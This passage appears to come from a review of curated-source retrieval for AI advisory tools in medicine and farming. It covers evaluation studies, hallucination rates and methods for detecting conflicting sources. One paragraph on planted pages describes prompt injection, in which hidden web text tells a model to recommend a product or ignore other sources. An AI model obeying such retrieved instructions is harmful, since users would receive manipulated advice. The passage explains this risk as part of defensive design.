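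Two physicians with neurology experience rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and a senior neurologist settled disagreements. They marked an answer "inaccurate" if it was somewhat incomplete or contained minor errors that could mislead, and "wrong" if it was incorrect, very incomplete or potentially harmful.

| | Correct, open web | Correct, allowlist | Change in mean rating (scale 0–2) |
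|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | +0.23 |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | +0.08 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | +0.08 |

OpenEvidence answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. All three Perplexity gains were statistically significant, though Sonar-Pro's was only barely so (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The allowlist also made the answers more consistent. With open search, Sonar's rating changed between repeats for nearly a third of the questions, and Masanneck and colleagues report that the allowlist roughly halved such variation.

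The results for wrong answers are less encouraging. On the open web, 11.7% of Sonar's answers were wrong, and the allowlist cut that by about a third. It hardly changed the rate for the two stronger versions, so nearly all of their improvement came from answers that would otherwise have been merely inaccurate. That improvement is still useful, but a hospital that already uses a strong model shouldn't count on an allowlist to prevent the most dangerous answers.

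Masanneck and colleagues also looked at whether an answer's rating depended on the kinds of source it cited. Sonar's answers had half the odds of a higher rating if they cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a news site, blog or general health portal (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.66). Halving the odds would reduce a 60% chance of being rated correct to about 43%. Sonar's answers had about twice the odds of a higher rating if they cited the academy or its journals (odds ratio 2.18, 1.64 to 2.89). For Sonar-Pro, the only significant effect came from citing the academy or its journals (odds ratio 6.85). For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source made a significant difference.

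These are correlations, and some may reflect how hard the questions were. If a guideline is unclear on a point, the search may turn up more blogs about it, and the question would be hard anyway. Masanneck and colleagues suggest that weaker models benefit most from not having to judge sources of mixed quality. That fits the figures, but Sonar-Reasoning-Pro gained about eight points from the allowlist even though nonprofessional sources had no significant effect on its ratings. Finding the right guideline more often probably helped it more than avoiding bad pages did.

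Finding the guideline wasn't always enough to answer correctly. Every Perplexity version did better on factual questions than on patient cases, with or without the allowlist (odds ratios 1.95 to 4.28). A patient case may require the model to combine several recommendations, which it still has to do when its sources are restricted.

### Tests written from the approved source

The neurology test has a design limitation. Its questions came from the academy's guidelines, and the allowlist directed each system to the academy's own websites for the answers. Access to those websites would therefore improve a system's score even if the guidelines were out of date.

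Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this but respond that they had paraphrased some of the guideline text, that the patient cases required more than matching words, and that no system came close to a perfect score. They also point out that OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature generally, performed similarly. They take this as a sign that authoritative sources mattered more than the particular website.

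The paraphrasing and imperfect scores do show that the systems weren't just copying an answer key. The comparison with OpenEvidence is less convincing. OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, close to the two stronger Perplexity versions on the open web and about five to seven points below those versions with the allowlist. If authoritative literature were enough by itself, we would expect OpenEvidence to score closer to the allowlist results. But it is a different system with an undisclosed design, so its score can't settle the question.

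Masanneck and colleagues propose testing this by keeping the same questions but restricting the search to European neurology guidelines. If accuracy stayed high, the authority of the sources would be the likelier explanation, and if it fell, access to the answer key would be. In an earlier study by members of the same team, GPT-4o, working only from the relevant academy guidelines, scored one or two points below the best allowlisted versions of Perplexity. A closed collection and an allowlist did about equally well when both contained the answers.

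Many tests of curated tools share this weakness, including the Conservation Evidence exam, whose questions came from the pages the models then searched. Such a test fairly checks whether a tool can find and read what is in its collection. It doesn't show how the tool performs when its approved source lacks the answer or is wrong, which is when the choice of scope matters most. A more informative exam would add questions based on another organization's guidance and questions the collection can't answer, with credit for reporting that the answer isn't there.

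### Local guidelines on a web dominated by American ones

Using two authorities that disagree is one way to avoid relying on a single answer key. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 fictitious cases in which a US society and a French, British, Canadian or European one recommend different scans, timing or technique. Such differences often have practical reasons. In acute stroke, for instance, US protocols favor a CT scan because it quickly rules out bleeding, while French practice emphasizes early MRI to find the cause.

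GPT-o3 from the United States, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China were tested in March and April 2025. When the prompt contained only the case, each model followed the US guideline in 27 of 30 cases. Asking in French made little difference, with the US guideline followed in 24 to 26 cases.

The team then told the models which guideline to follow, once for each side of every disagreement. The models worked first from the guideline's name alone, then with web search, and then with the full guideline attached as a PDF. The table shows the share of answers that followed the requested guideline.

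| | Name only: US | Name only: other | Web search: US | Web search: other | PDF: US | PDF: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 30.0% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 30.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Naming a French or British guideline was not enough. Web search helped a good deal, although Bazerbachi and colleagues count it as an improvement only for GPT-o3 and Mistral Large. Supplying the document worked best for every model. The model then only has to read the guideline, without first finding it among many pages on the same subject. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from faulty PDF conversion or from passages buried in long documents.

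Each percentage is based on 30 cases, so one case changes it by more than three points. GPT-o3 got three more cases right with the PDF than with web search for each kind of guideline, and newer models may search well enough to narrow that gap further. According to the abstract, the PDFs restored accuracy to above 90% for all models, but in the detailed results Mistral Large reached only 86.7% and DeepSeek R1 exactly 90% across both kinds of guideline.

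An authoritative source can still be the wrong one for a particular user. An allowlist of respected American societies would pass any quality check and still steer a hospital in Lille towards American practice. A designer therefore has to list the bodies whose guidance applies where the user works.

### Narrow sources and general chatbots

Two studies compare tools built on a narrow set of sources with general-purpose models. One comes from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which maintains About Herbs, a database of 317 entries on herbs, vitamins and minerals. For *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) built a tool on 26 of these entries, including those on turmeric, cannabis and vitamin D. They asked it and nine general models five common questions about each substance, covering topics such as safety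 and interactions with cancer drugs. Three reviewers, who didn't know which model had written each answer, judged the 1,300 answers for correctness, completeness and conciseness.

In Hou and colleagues' combined ratings, the tool was correct for 24 of the 26 substances, compared with 16 for the best general models. It was complete for 22, compared with 23, and concise for all 26, compared with 17. The database thus seems to have removed false statements without making the answers much more complete.

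There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. The general models were old, with versions from 2023 and 2024, and their scores follow an odd pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, tied for the best general model on both correctness and completeness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and all three Llama models, one with 405 billion parameters, gave complete answers for at most one substance in 26. It's hard to believe that they knew so much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the ratings may partly reflect how the models laid out their answers.

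The test also covered only substances in the tool's database. Hou and colleagues note that the tool can't use evidence newer than the database and might mishandle everyday wording such as "hangover". Because the test compared the tool with models that lacked the database, the result doesn't show how a closed collection compares with a good web search.

The narrow tool had less of an advantage in the other comparison. GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, from a US source of weed-management advice, compares ExtensionBot with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google Gemini. ExtensionBot aims to draw only on material from Cooperative Extension, the American university services that advise farmers. Four Extension scientists asked 24 questions of the kind farmers ask them and rated each answer from 0 to 3. ChatGPT got 60% of the available points, ExtensionBot came third with 54%, and the lowest score was 51%.

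ExtensionBot did better on questions about herbicide labels, the legally binding instructions for each product. It scored 43% and the general chatbots between 19% and 33%, though all of these scores were low. The scientists asked, for example, whether farmers can use the herbicide clethodim against grasses in alfalfa. All four chatbots correctly answered yes, but none told the farmer to read the label, and each left out important qualifications, such as that some grasses aren't susceptible or that mixing the product with others can weaken it.

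Michael Flessner, one of the testers, blamed part of the problem on the many versions of each label online, when the only one that counts is the one on the jug. A closed collection of current labels only would deal with this, but it wouldn't stop a model from omitting half the conditions on a long label, which the testers saw repeatedly.

On other questions, ExtensionBot's small set of sources was sometimes a strength and sometimes a weakness. Asked how to tell whether a weed has survived because of herbicide resistance, it drew on a handful of fact sheets and gave a succinct answer that its tester praised. Gemini stated that resistance causes only one in ten herbicide failures, a figure the tester couldn't trace. But when another tester asked about killing weeds with flame, ChatGPT covered everything from seed biology to costs, while ExtensionBot's answer was accurate but shallow.

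The test had 24 questions on several topics, so a few answers could change the ranking, and the chatbots often answered differently when asked again. The testers also work in the advisory system that supplies ExtensionBot's material, so they may have preferred its style of answer. ExtensionBot was the only one of the four chatbots that consistently linked to its sources, which was its clearest advantage and doesn't depend on the testers' taste.

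### More literature, but also more invention

Web access should help most where the literature is large and scattered. *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection* (Wyckhuys, 2025) compared two systems' answers about how well predators, parasites, microbes, plant extracts and farming practices control crop pests. DeepSeek-R1 could search the web, while the free version of ChatGPT-4o worked without it. For three insect pests, DeepSeek listed 1.6 to 2.4 times as many control agents and methods as ChatGPT, and reported consulting about 5 to 50 times as many publications.

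The publication counts deserve little trust, because they are the models' own reports. For the silverleaf whitefly, ChatGPT's count for China alone came to 122% of its count for the whole world. The two systems also differ in much more than web access, so the comparison can't isolate what searching contributed. (A proper test would run the same model with and without retrieval.)

Wyckhuys credits DeepSeek with consistency because its field figures closely followed its laboratory figures. Real results tend to show this pattern, but so would invented laboratory figures that were each reduced by a fifth to produce a field figure. Some of DeepSeek's figures were certainly invented. It reported that planting hedgerows reduced a pest by 85% to 87% in the laboratory, although hedgerows can't be planted there, and it described a whitefly virus that doesn't exist. Both systems gave high success rates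 against whiteflies for two microbes that have never been recorded affecting them. The systems were more reliable on the broad picture, and Wyckhuys found that many of their headline figures for well-known agents agreed with published work.

A follow-up by Wyckhuys, Akutse and colleagues, *Human versus machine*, tested three systems with web access: ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and ScholarAI, a plug-in that connects ChatGPT to academic databases. It compared their answers about the natural enemies of the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that damages maize, with a near-exhaustive review that Wyckhuys had published with others in 2024. The systems' individual figures ranged from 99% below the published value to about 85 times as high. All three overlooked a parasitic fly that attacks up to 55% of the caterpillars in parts of Central America. They also miscited real papers, for example by using reviews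 that cover only parasitoids (insects whose young develop in or on a host) as sources on predators.

Searching more didn't make a system more accurate. DeepSeek reported screening the most papers, but ChatGPT's figures were closest to the human review. Wyckhuys and colleagues concede that the review may also contain errors, but these wouldn't be large enough to explain an 85-fold difference. A farmer choosing which insect to release needs the correct figure for that insect, and in these tests neither web access nor a long list of references was good evidence that a figure was correct.

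### Neglected and planted pages

Much of what is wrong with web content is due to neglect. Old herbicide labels stay online because no one takes them down, and a page on a drug may predate its latest safety warning. These pages were accurate when written and may come from reputable publishers, so an allowlist won't exclude them if they are on an approved site. A tool can filter out some outdated pages by checking dates and version numbers, if the pages include them.

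Some web pages are written to influence readers. Hou and colleagues point to growing misinformation about cancer treatments and natural products that supposedly cure cancer, and sellers of such products have a reason to publish pages that match patients' questions. If many sites copy the same claim, it can look as though independent sources agree. A tool that retrieves five passages could then return five versions of one advertisement.

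A planted page can also contain instructions for the model, such as to recommend a certain product or ignore other sources. The model may follow them because retrieved text goes into the same prompt as the designer's instructions. A person might never notice them, because web pages can contain text that browsers don't display. Developers can mark retrieved text as material to read and not as instructions to obey, but the model still processes both as text.

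The narrower scopes reduce these risks but don't remove them. An allowlist keeps out pages on unknown sites, but an approved site may accept comments from the public, or an attacker may break into it. A false document can enter a closed collection only if it gets past the people or programs that select the contents. The protection this gives depends on whether somebody reads each document before adding it.

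### When the base has no answer

If the vetted collection has nothing on a question, the tool can report that and stop, widen the search, or, as AgroLLM does, let the model answer from memory. The risk of answering from memory depends on how much the model learned about the subject in training and how it responds when it lacks the answer.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures both. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in fields that include health, law and engineering. A model loses points for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. The firm also calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

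$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This formula excludes correct answers and gives the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

OpenAI's models have guessed far more often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though both figures predate the test's October revision. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But accuracy doesn't show how often a model guesses. On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly,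 yet Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher overall, 54 to 46, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

The difference matters a lot in a fallback. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would give wrong answers to 16 of the other 400, and one with a rate of 51% would give wrong answers to 204. The proportion of wrong answers could be higher in a real tool, because the curated base has already dealt with the common questions. The remaining questions are likely to be unusual, and the model is less likely to have learned about them in training.

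Refusing to answer avoids these errors only if the tool actually refuses. If the prompt tells the model to decline when the passages are insufficient, the model still makes the decision and may guess instead. In a stricter design, the surrounding program checks the passages for relevance and, if none pass, shows a fixed message without asking the model for an answer. The user then gets no help, however, and may well ask a general chatbot that has none of the tool's safeguards.

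A refusal is more useful if the tool states whether the collection has no entry on the subject or reviewers searched for studies of the action and found none. If there is no entry, a conservation manager can look elsewhere, but a search that found no studies means that nobody has shown the action to work, which is worth knowing before paying for it. Many actions in Conservation Evidence have no studies, and a tool that filled these gaps from the web or from memory would hide that from the manager.

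Widening the search makes sense where a rough answer is better than none and mistakes are easy to correct. A farmer who asks about an unfamiliar insect may find linked web pages a useful start. For a drug dose or a herbicide's legal limits, it is probably safer to refuse and direct the user to the official document. A wider search can still be limited to approved websites. Masanneck and colleagues outline a "source selector", a small model that would read each question and choose an allowlist to suit the medical specialty, the type of question and the user's role. A second model would then answer only from those sites. They haven't tested this design, and its accuracy would depend on the selector choosing the right specialty.

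A layered tool stops at the first layer that provides an answer, so if the curated entry is out of date, the tool won't find a newer trial that contradicts it. To catch such cases, it has to search the outer layers even when the inner one has an answer, and then compare the results.

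## Detecting that two sources disagree

A rule to follow the curated source when sources conflict works only if the tool detects the conflict. If the tool misses it, both passages go into the prompt and the model resolves the conflict as it writes, leaving no record of it. False conflicts also do harm. Suppose a guideline gives a dose for adults and a newer paper gives a lower dose for children. A tool that treats these as conflicting will discard the paper, and a child may get the adult dose.

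*A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts* defines two texts as contradictory when they make claims about the same fact that cannot both be true at the same time. Most of the work in detecting a contradiction is establishing that both texts concern the same fact.

### Extracting claims and matching terms

A passage usually makes several claims, so the program first splits it into individual claims, typically with a language model. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a system for handling conflicting evidence, instructs the model to preserve dates, quantities, names, negations and the period a claim covers. *TriQua* (2026) stores each claim as a triple, like the facts in a knowledge graph, and attaches its conditions as qualifiers, so "Drug A lowers blood pressure" can keep the condition "in adults over 60".

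Language models do this fairly well. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a method for checking veterinary answers, reports a manual check of 120 randomly chosen segments that found problems in 11. The model hadn't invented or omitted any claims, but in five cases it had slightly changed the meaning, which can be enough to create or hide a conflict.

The program then has to match "paracetamol" in one text with "acetaminophen" in another, because both name the same drug. An ontology helps by giving both names the same identifier. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) divides this matching into five steps: spotting the term, extracting it, choosing an ontology, finding the standard entry and linking it to its identifier.

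Language models do not reliably recall those identifiers. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 label hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. Without retrieval, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes they produced did not exist in the current US edition. Every SNOMED code ends in a check digit that a program can calculate from the other digits. Most of the invented codes had the wrong check digit, so a simple filter would catch them. About another 4% to 5% were real codes that the publisher had retired, which the check digit can't reveal.

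When the models had to choose from five codes found by a search, invented codes almost disappeared, but the models still found only about a quarter of the reference labels. That second figure warrants caution because Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival tool, and the tool supplied many of those labels. They acknowledge this bias, which doesn't affect the count of invented codes.

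Matching errors can cause errors in conflict detection. The program may never compare two passages about the same drug if they get different codes, and it may report a false conflict if two drugs get the same code.

### Aligning the scope of two claims

Units are the easiest part of scope to align. Seeding rates of 40 kg per acre and 99 kg per hectare look different but are nearly equal. Population, date and jurisdiction usually require a closer reading because they may appear only in a heading or in a paper's methods section.

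Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, list 13 kinds of context that can explain an apparent conflict between biomedical findings. They include population, geography, time period, laboratory method, disease subtype and the definition of the outcome, with a final slot for unknown factors. Their opening example concerns the antibiotic colistin and its breakpoint, the concentration that laboratories use to separate susceptible bacteria from resistant ones:

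- A colistin breakpoint of 2 mg/L correctly identifies susceptible *Acinetobacter baumannii* in Greek intensive care units.
- The same breakpoint misclassifies 30% of colistin-resistant *A. baumannii* in a Thai surveillance study.

A simple comparison finds the same drug, bacterium and breakpoint with opposite verdicts. Aligning the remaining details gives a different picture:

| | First claim | Second claim |
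|---|---|---|
| Drug and breakpoint | Colistin, 2 mg/L | Colistin, 2 mg/L |
| Bacterium | *A. baumannii* | *A. baumannii* |
| Place | Greek intensive care units | Thai surveillance study |
| Samples concerned | Susceptible | Resistant |
| Result | Classified correctly | 30% misclassified |

Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference to geography, bacterial strains and laboratory method. Another, simpler explanation is that a breakpoint can classify every susceptible sample correctly and still misclassify 30% of the resistant ones, so both sentences could be true of a single hospital. The tool should keep both claims and the scope of each, because a doctor in Thailand needs to know about the second.

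The list of contexts is a useful checklist, but the benchmark built around it is weak. A small language model labelled most of the pairs, and its labels matched those of a model from another family only 64% of the time, not much better than chance (Cohen's κ 0.20).

A model's expectations can also affect how it compares findings. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) presents puzzles about 12 laboratories in which a copying accident had swapped increases and decreases in some laboratories' records. If two laboratories ran the same experiment and reported opposite results, exactly one of them had swapped records. The best solution fitted 23 of the 24 clues, and a rival solution fitted 22.

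When Zeevi and colleagues wrote the clues as bare logic, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best solution in 90% of 48 cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When they rewrote the same clues as laboratory reports that made the rival solution look more biologically plausible, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 65% and Claude's to 27%. All but one of Claude's wrong answers were the plausible rival. Claude's success rate rose to 79% when they removed the difference in plausibility.

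Adding a one-sentence hint helped Claude almost as much as presenting the puzzles as bare logic. With the plausible rival still in place, Claude scored 44% when asked to put the evidence in formal terms, and 92% when the prompt also said that two laboratories had performed each experiment. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The puzzles are artificial, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the clues is always better science than following biological expectations. Still, a tool should probably pair up comparable claims before it asks a model whether they conflict, especially if the new evidence is surprising.

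### Testing for contradiction

Some older systems that work on triples treat two statements as contradictory if they have the same subject and object but opposite relations, such as "A causes B" and "A prevents B". *Towards medical knowmetrics* describes this rule. The rule ignores conditions, so it would report a contradiction for a drug that causes a symptom at high doses and prevents it at low ones.

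A language model can take conditions into account. *EvoTrustRAG* has a model judge whether the retrieved passages support a claim, contradict it or don't contain enough information. It uses "contradicted" only when a passage gives an incompatible value or denies the claim, so silence doesn't count as disagreement. But detecting contradictions is harder than extracting claims. The *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) tested the existing checker RefChecker on legal questions. RefChecker extracted claims very well but missed many real contradictions and reported others that didn't exist.

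Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, use a language model only to translate the text and leave the test to a logic program. The model turns each recommendation into a rule with a condition *C* and an action *A*, using standard medical codes and a fixed list of actions. A solver, which works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks whether any patient could meet both conditions. In outline:

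$$\text{conflict}(R_1, R_2) \iff (C_1 \wedge C_2 \text{ is satisfiable}) \text{ and } A_1 \text{ opposes } A_2$$

Xie and Du applied this to 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. After correcting the translated rules by hand, they found 2,594 conflicting pairs of rules. Only 37 pairs gave conflicting advice for exactly the same patients. In 2,442 pairs (94%, although the paper reports 90.6%), the conflict arose only for patients who met two overlapping conditions.

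Two guidelines can both be right and still conflict for a particular patient. For example, one may recommend a drug for patients with type 2 diabetes and reduced kidney function, while another rules it out for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure. If a patient has all three conditions, ranking the guidelines won't resolve the conflict, because the doctor has to weigh protecting the kidneys against the immediate danger of low blood pressure. The tool should report this as a clash between recommendations for one patient, not as an error in either source.

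Translation was the weak point. An expert checked 565 rules and found 80.1% exactly right. More than half of the errors came from lost context, such as a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" that no longer mentioned type 2 diabetes.

Even with those errors left in, the system found 90% of the conflicts in a test of 226 pairs of rules, while GPT-5 found 19%. However, Xie and Du built the test from their system's own output, which experts then corrected. Conflicts the system had overlooked were unlikely to get into the test, so 90% is probably too high. This bias doesn't explain GPT-5's low score.

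### Five kinds of disagreement

When a tool finds different answers, the right response depends on why they differ. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five situations and specifies a response to each. One of the five is agreement, since a tool also has to avoid reporting a disagreement that doesn't exist.

| Type | Example question | Appropriate response | Questions in the benchmark |
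|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the newest answer, perhaps mentioning older ones | 62 |
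| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source | 5 |

Answers are complementary if one person could reasonably accept all of them, and conflicting otherwise. The colistin claims are complementary by this test.

The CONFLICTS benchmark has 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 sources each. For most questions, these were Google's top results. Two annotators labelled each question independently and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. Among the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at identifying the type of conflict, with 65.3% accuracy.

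Cattan and colleagues also had models answer the questions, and another language model judged whether each response suited the type of conflict. With a plain prompt, 59% to 68% of responses were suitable. Most of the unsuitable ones were still grounded, since the sources supported at least 90% of the factual sentences in every model's answers. The more common problem was that a model hedged when the sources agreed, or presented one side when they didn't. On conflicting opinions, the best model responded appropriately only 36.2% of the time.

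Giving models the true type raised the share of appropriate responses by 24 points on average, though some of that gain is expected because the type determines the judge's criteria. Having models predict the type before answering raised the share by 9 points on average, and raised the best model's score on conflicting opinions from 36.2% to 73.3%. A designer can therefore get part of the benefit by adding a step to the prompt.

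### Newer and cheaper detectors

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues tested newer ones on CONFLICTS in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the conflict type correctly for 70.0% of 406 test questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% on the same questions and 60.7% on the full set, for which Cattan and colleagues had reported 65.3%. Progress on this task has been modest, at least among Google's smaller and faster models. Khatri and colleagues didn't test the strongest models available.

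They were mainly interested in decision models, which choose among fixed options and give a probability for each without writing text. The 11 they tested scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. The paid ones cost $0.04 to $0.41 per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For eight of the 11, sending Gemini only the quarter of questions on which the decision model was least confident gave results statistically indistinguishable from Gemini's own, at 25% to 37% of the cost.

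In other tests in the study, shuffling the search results changed the predicted type for 5% to 42% of questions, depending on the decision model (9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash). Removing the publication dates made no measurable difference to accuracy, so the models seem to recognize old pages from their wording. They could therefore miss an outdated guideline written in the present tense, and comparing stored dates would be safer in such cases.

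In another test, 96 questions each had one false answer planted among sources that otherwise agreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these cases as misinformation, and the decision models labelled between 7% and 67%. The decision models' probabilities distinguished source sets with a planted answer from unaltered ones better than their final labels did. A tool could therefore warn users at a lower probability, though this would cause more false alarms.

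It is less clear how much a predicted conflict type improves the final answer. When Khatri and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write and judge the answers, 87.9% were rated appropriate without a type, 91.6% with a predicted type and 95.3% with the true one. With a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, predicted types brought no gain (91.1% without, 89.7% with), but true types still did (96.8%). Cattan and colleagues had rated only 65.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers without a type as appropriate, so the ratings depend heavily on the judge.

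Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, look for conflicts between individual documents. Five retrieved documents make ten pairs, and asking a language model about every pair is slow. Their system first runs a small classifier on each pair and consults GPT-4o-mini only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. On pairs from a test set into which GPT-4o had inserted conflicts, the results were:

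| | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89.2% | Almost nothing |
| Classifier, then language model if unsure | 90.8% | $0.026 |
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | $0.068 |

The combination cuts costs by 62%, or about four cents a question, but lowers accuracy by more than four points. For drug doses, the full check seems worth the money. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, was 88.7% on the inserted conflicts and 83.4% on naturally ambiguous questions.

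Wang and colleagues distinguish factual, temporal and opinion conflicts. Their example of a temporal conflict is a 2010 guideline recommending 400 IU of vitamin D and a 2020 guideline recommending 600 to 800 IU. The classifier compares whole documents and has no step for aligning units or populations. If the higher figure applied only to older people, the system might not detect this.

Detecting conflicts is also useful only if the tool doesn't then discard too much. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) found that models asked directly which retrieved snippets were inconsistent tended to discard too many. Locating conflicts step by step preserved more useful evidence.

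### Conflicts in graphs and with model memory

A program can find some conflicts in a knowledge graph by looking for incompatible values in the same field. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) gives the example of a genetic variant that the ClinVar database lists as "Pathogenic" and a newer study reclassifies as "Likely Benign". Graphs often combine databases downloaded at different times, so such conflicts can arise without anyone making an error. Unless each link records its source's version and date, a program can't tell whether the disagreement is scientific or one of the copies is out of date.

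Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use a graph to detect a different kind of conflict, between retrieved facts and the model's memory. Their system extracts triples from the retrieved text, links them into a graph and selects paths through it that bear on the question. The model answers once from memory and once with each path. The system then measures the entropy of each answer, which is higher the more evenly the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens:

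$$H = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i^{(t)} \log_2 P_i^{(t)}$$

Here *L* is the length of the answer in tokens, and *P* is the probability of the *i*-th likeliest token at position *t*. For a path *r*, the system calculates the change from the answer given from memory:

$$\Delta H_r = H_{\text{with } r} - H_{\text{memory}}$$

If the rise exceeds a threshold (1 for two of the models tested, 3 for the third), the system flags the path as conflicting with the model's memory. It gives the model only the flagged paths for the final answer, on the assumption that the retrieved facts are right.

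On four question sets, GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 68.6% with ordinary retrieval and 76.5% with the best rival method. With the other two models, the method beat that rival by less than one percentage point. These scores show that the whole system improves answers, but they don't measure how accurately entropy identifies conflicts.

Entropy may not always rise when a document conflicts with the model's memory. For example, a model might answer from memory that the capital of France is Paris and, given a false document, answer Tokyo with equal confidence. The entropy would stay the same even though the answer changed. Entropy can also rise because a passage is confusing. *ConflictRAG* detects conflicts more directly by comparing the model's answers with and without the documents. This method correctly detected whether there was a conflict in 81% of a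 sample of 100. Neither method finds a conflict between two retrieved sources.

### Ontologies as checkers

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* tests whether an expert-written ontology is the best at exposing contradictions when language models answer questions by writing database queries over a knowledge graph. The study covers queries rather than pairs of texts, but a tool that checked retrieved statements against an ontology would face similar problems.

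In an invented example from the study, an ontology states that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person. A query for Dublin's birth date breaks these rules, so the checker flags it. The checker also flags a sensible query for Dublin's population if the ontology doesn't list "population". If the question is who founded Dublin, a query for people born there passes because it is valid, even though it answers a different question.

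The main tests used UniProt, a protein database. Its curators had written one ontology, and a program derived another by recording which patterns occur at least five times in the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote several more from a summary of the data, some with the names hidden so that it couldn't rely on its memory of UniProt. Seven models answered 210 questions three times each, and 3,383 of their answers contained a query that the checkers could examine. The researchers also planted errors in correct queries.

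| Checker | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Planted errors flagged | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Model-written, first draft | 6.7% | 3.2% | 54.5% | 1.2% |
| Model-written, second draft | 8.6% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 6.3% |
| Model-written, third draft | 43.4% | 24.3% | 69.6% | 29.4% |
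| Model-written, names hidden | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55–56% | 1.2–1.3% |
| Curated and data-derived together | 19.5% | 17.8% | 80.0% | 23.6% |
| No ontology, flag empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |

The curated ontology flagged more of the models' wrong answers than the data-derived one, but it flagged correct answers almost as readily. Only 17.1% of its flags fell on wrong answers, which is about what random flagging would achieve, since 15.5% of all the answers were wrong. The data-derived ontology did better on this measure, with 29.9% of its flags on wrong answers, but it missed more than nine in ten wrong answers.

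Planted errors made every checker look better than it was. Most planted errors produced queries that returned nothing, which a program can detect without an ontology, while the models' real mistakes usually returned plausible results. The comparison also favoured the data-derived ontology, because it can't flag patterns that are common in the data it came from and because the researchers used its map of the data to create many of the planted errors.

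Most of the curated ontology's false alarms came from terms that the database used but the ontology didn't declare. Most of the rest arose because the checker treated missing information as a violation. For example, suppose the ontology states that a property belongs to proteins, and an entry has that property but no recorded type. A person would infer that the entry is a protein, but the checker reports an error. Some rules also contradicted the data. One UniProt property was supposed to hold decimal numbers, but all 139 of its values were integers.

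Other graphs gave worse results. The curated ontology for Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, lacked four heavily used properties, and the check wrongly flagged 23% to 63% of correct answers, depending on the model. On a large private graph, the check wrongly flagged 56% to 73%. An expert spent three hours matching that ontology's terms to the data, but the false alarms increased.

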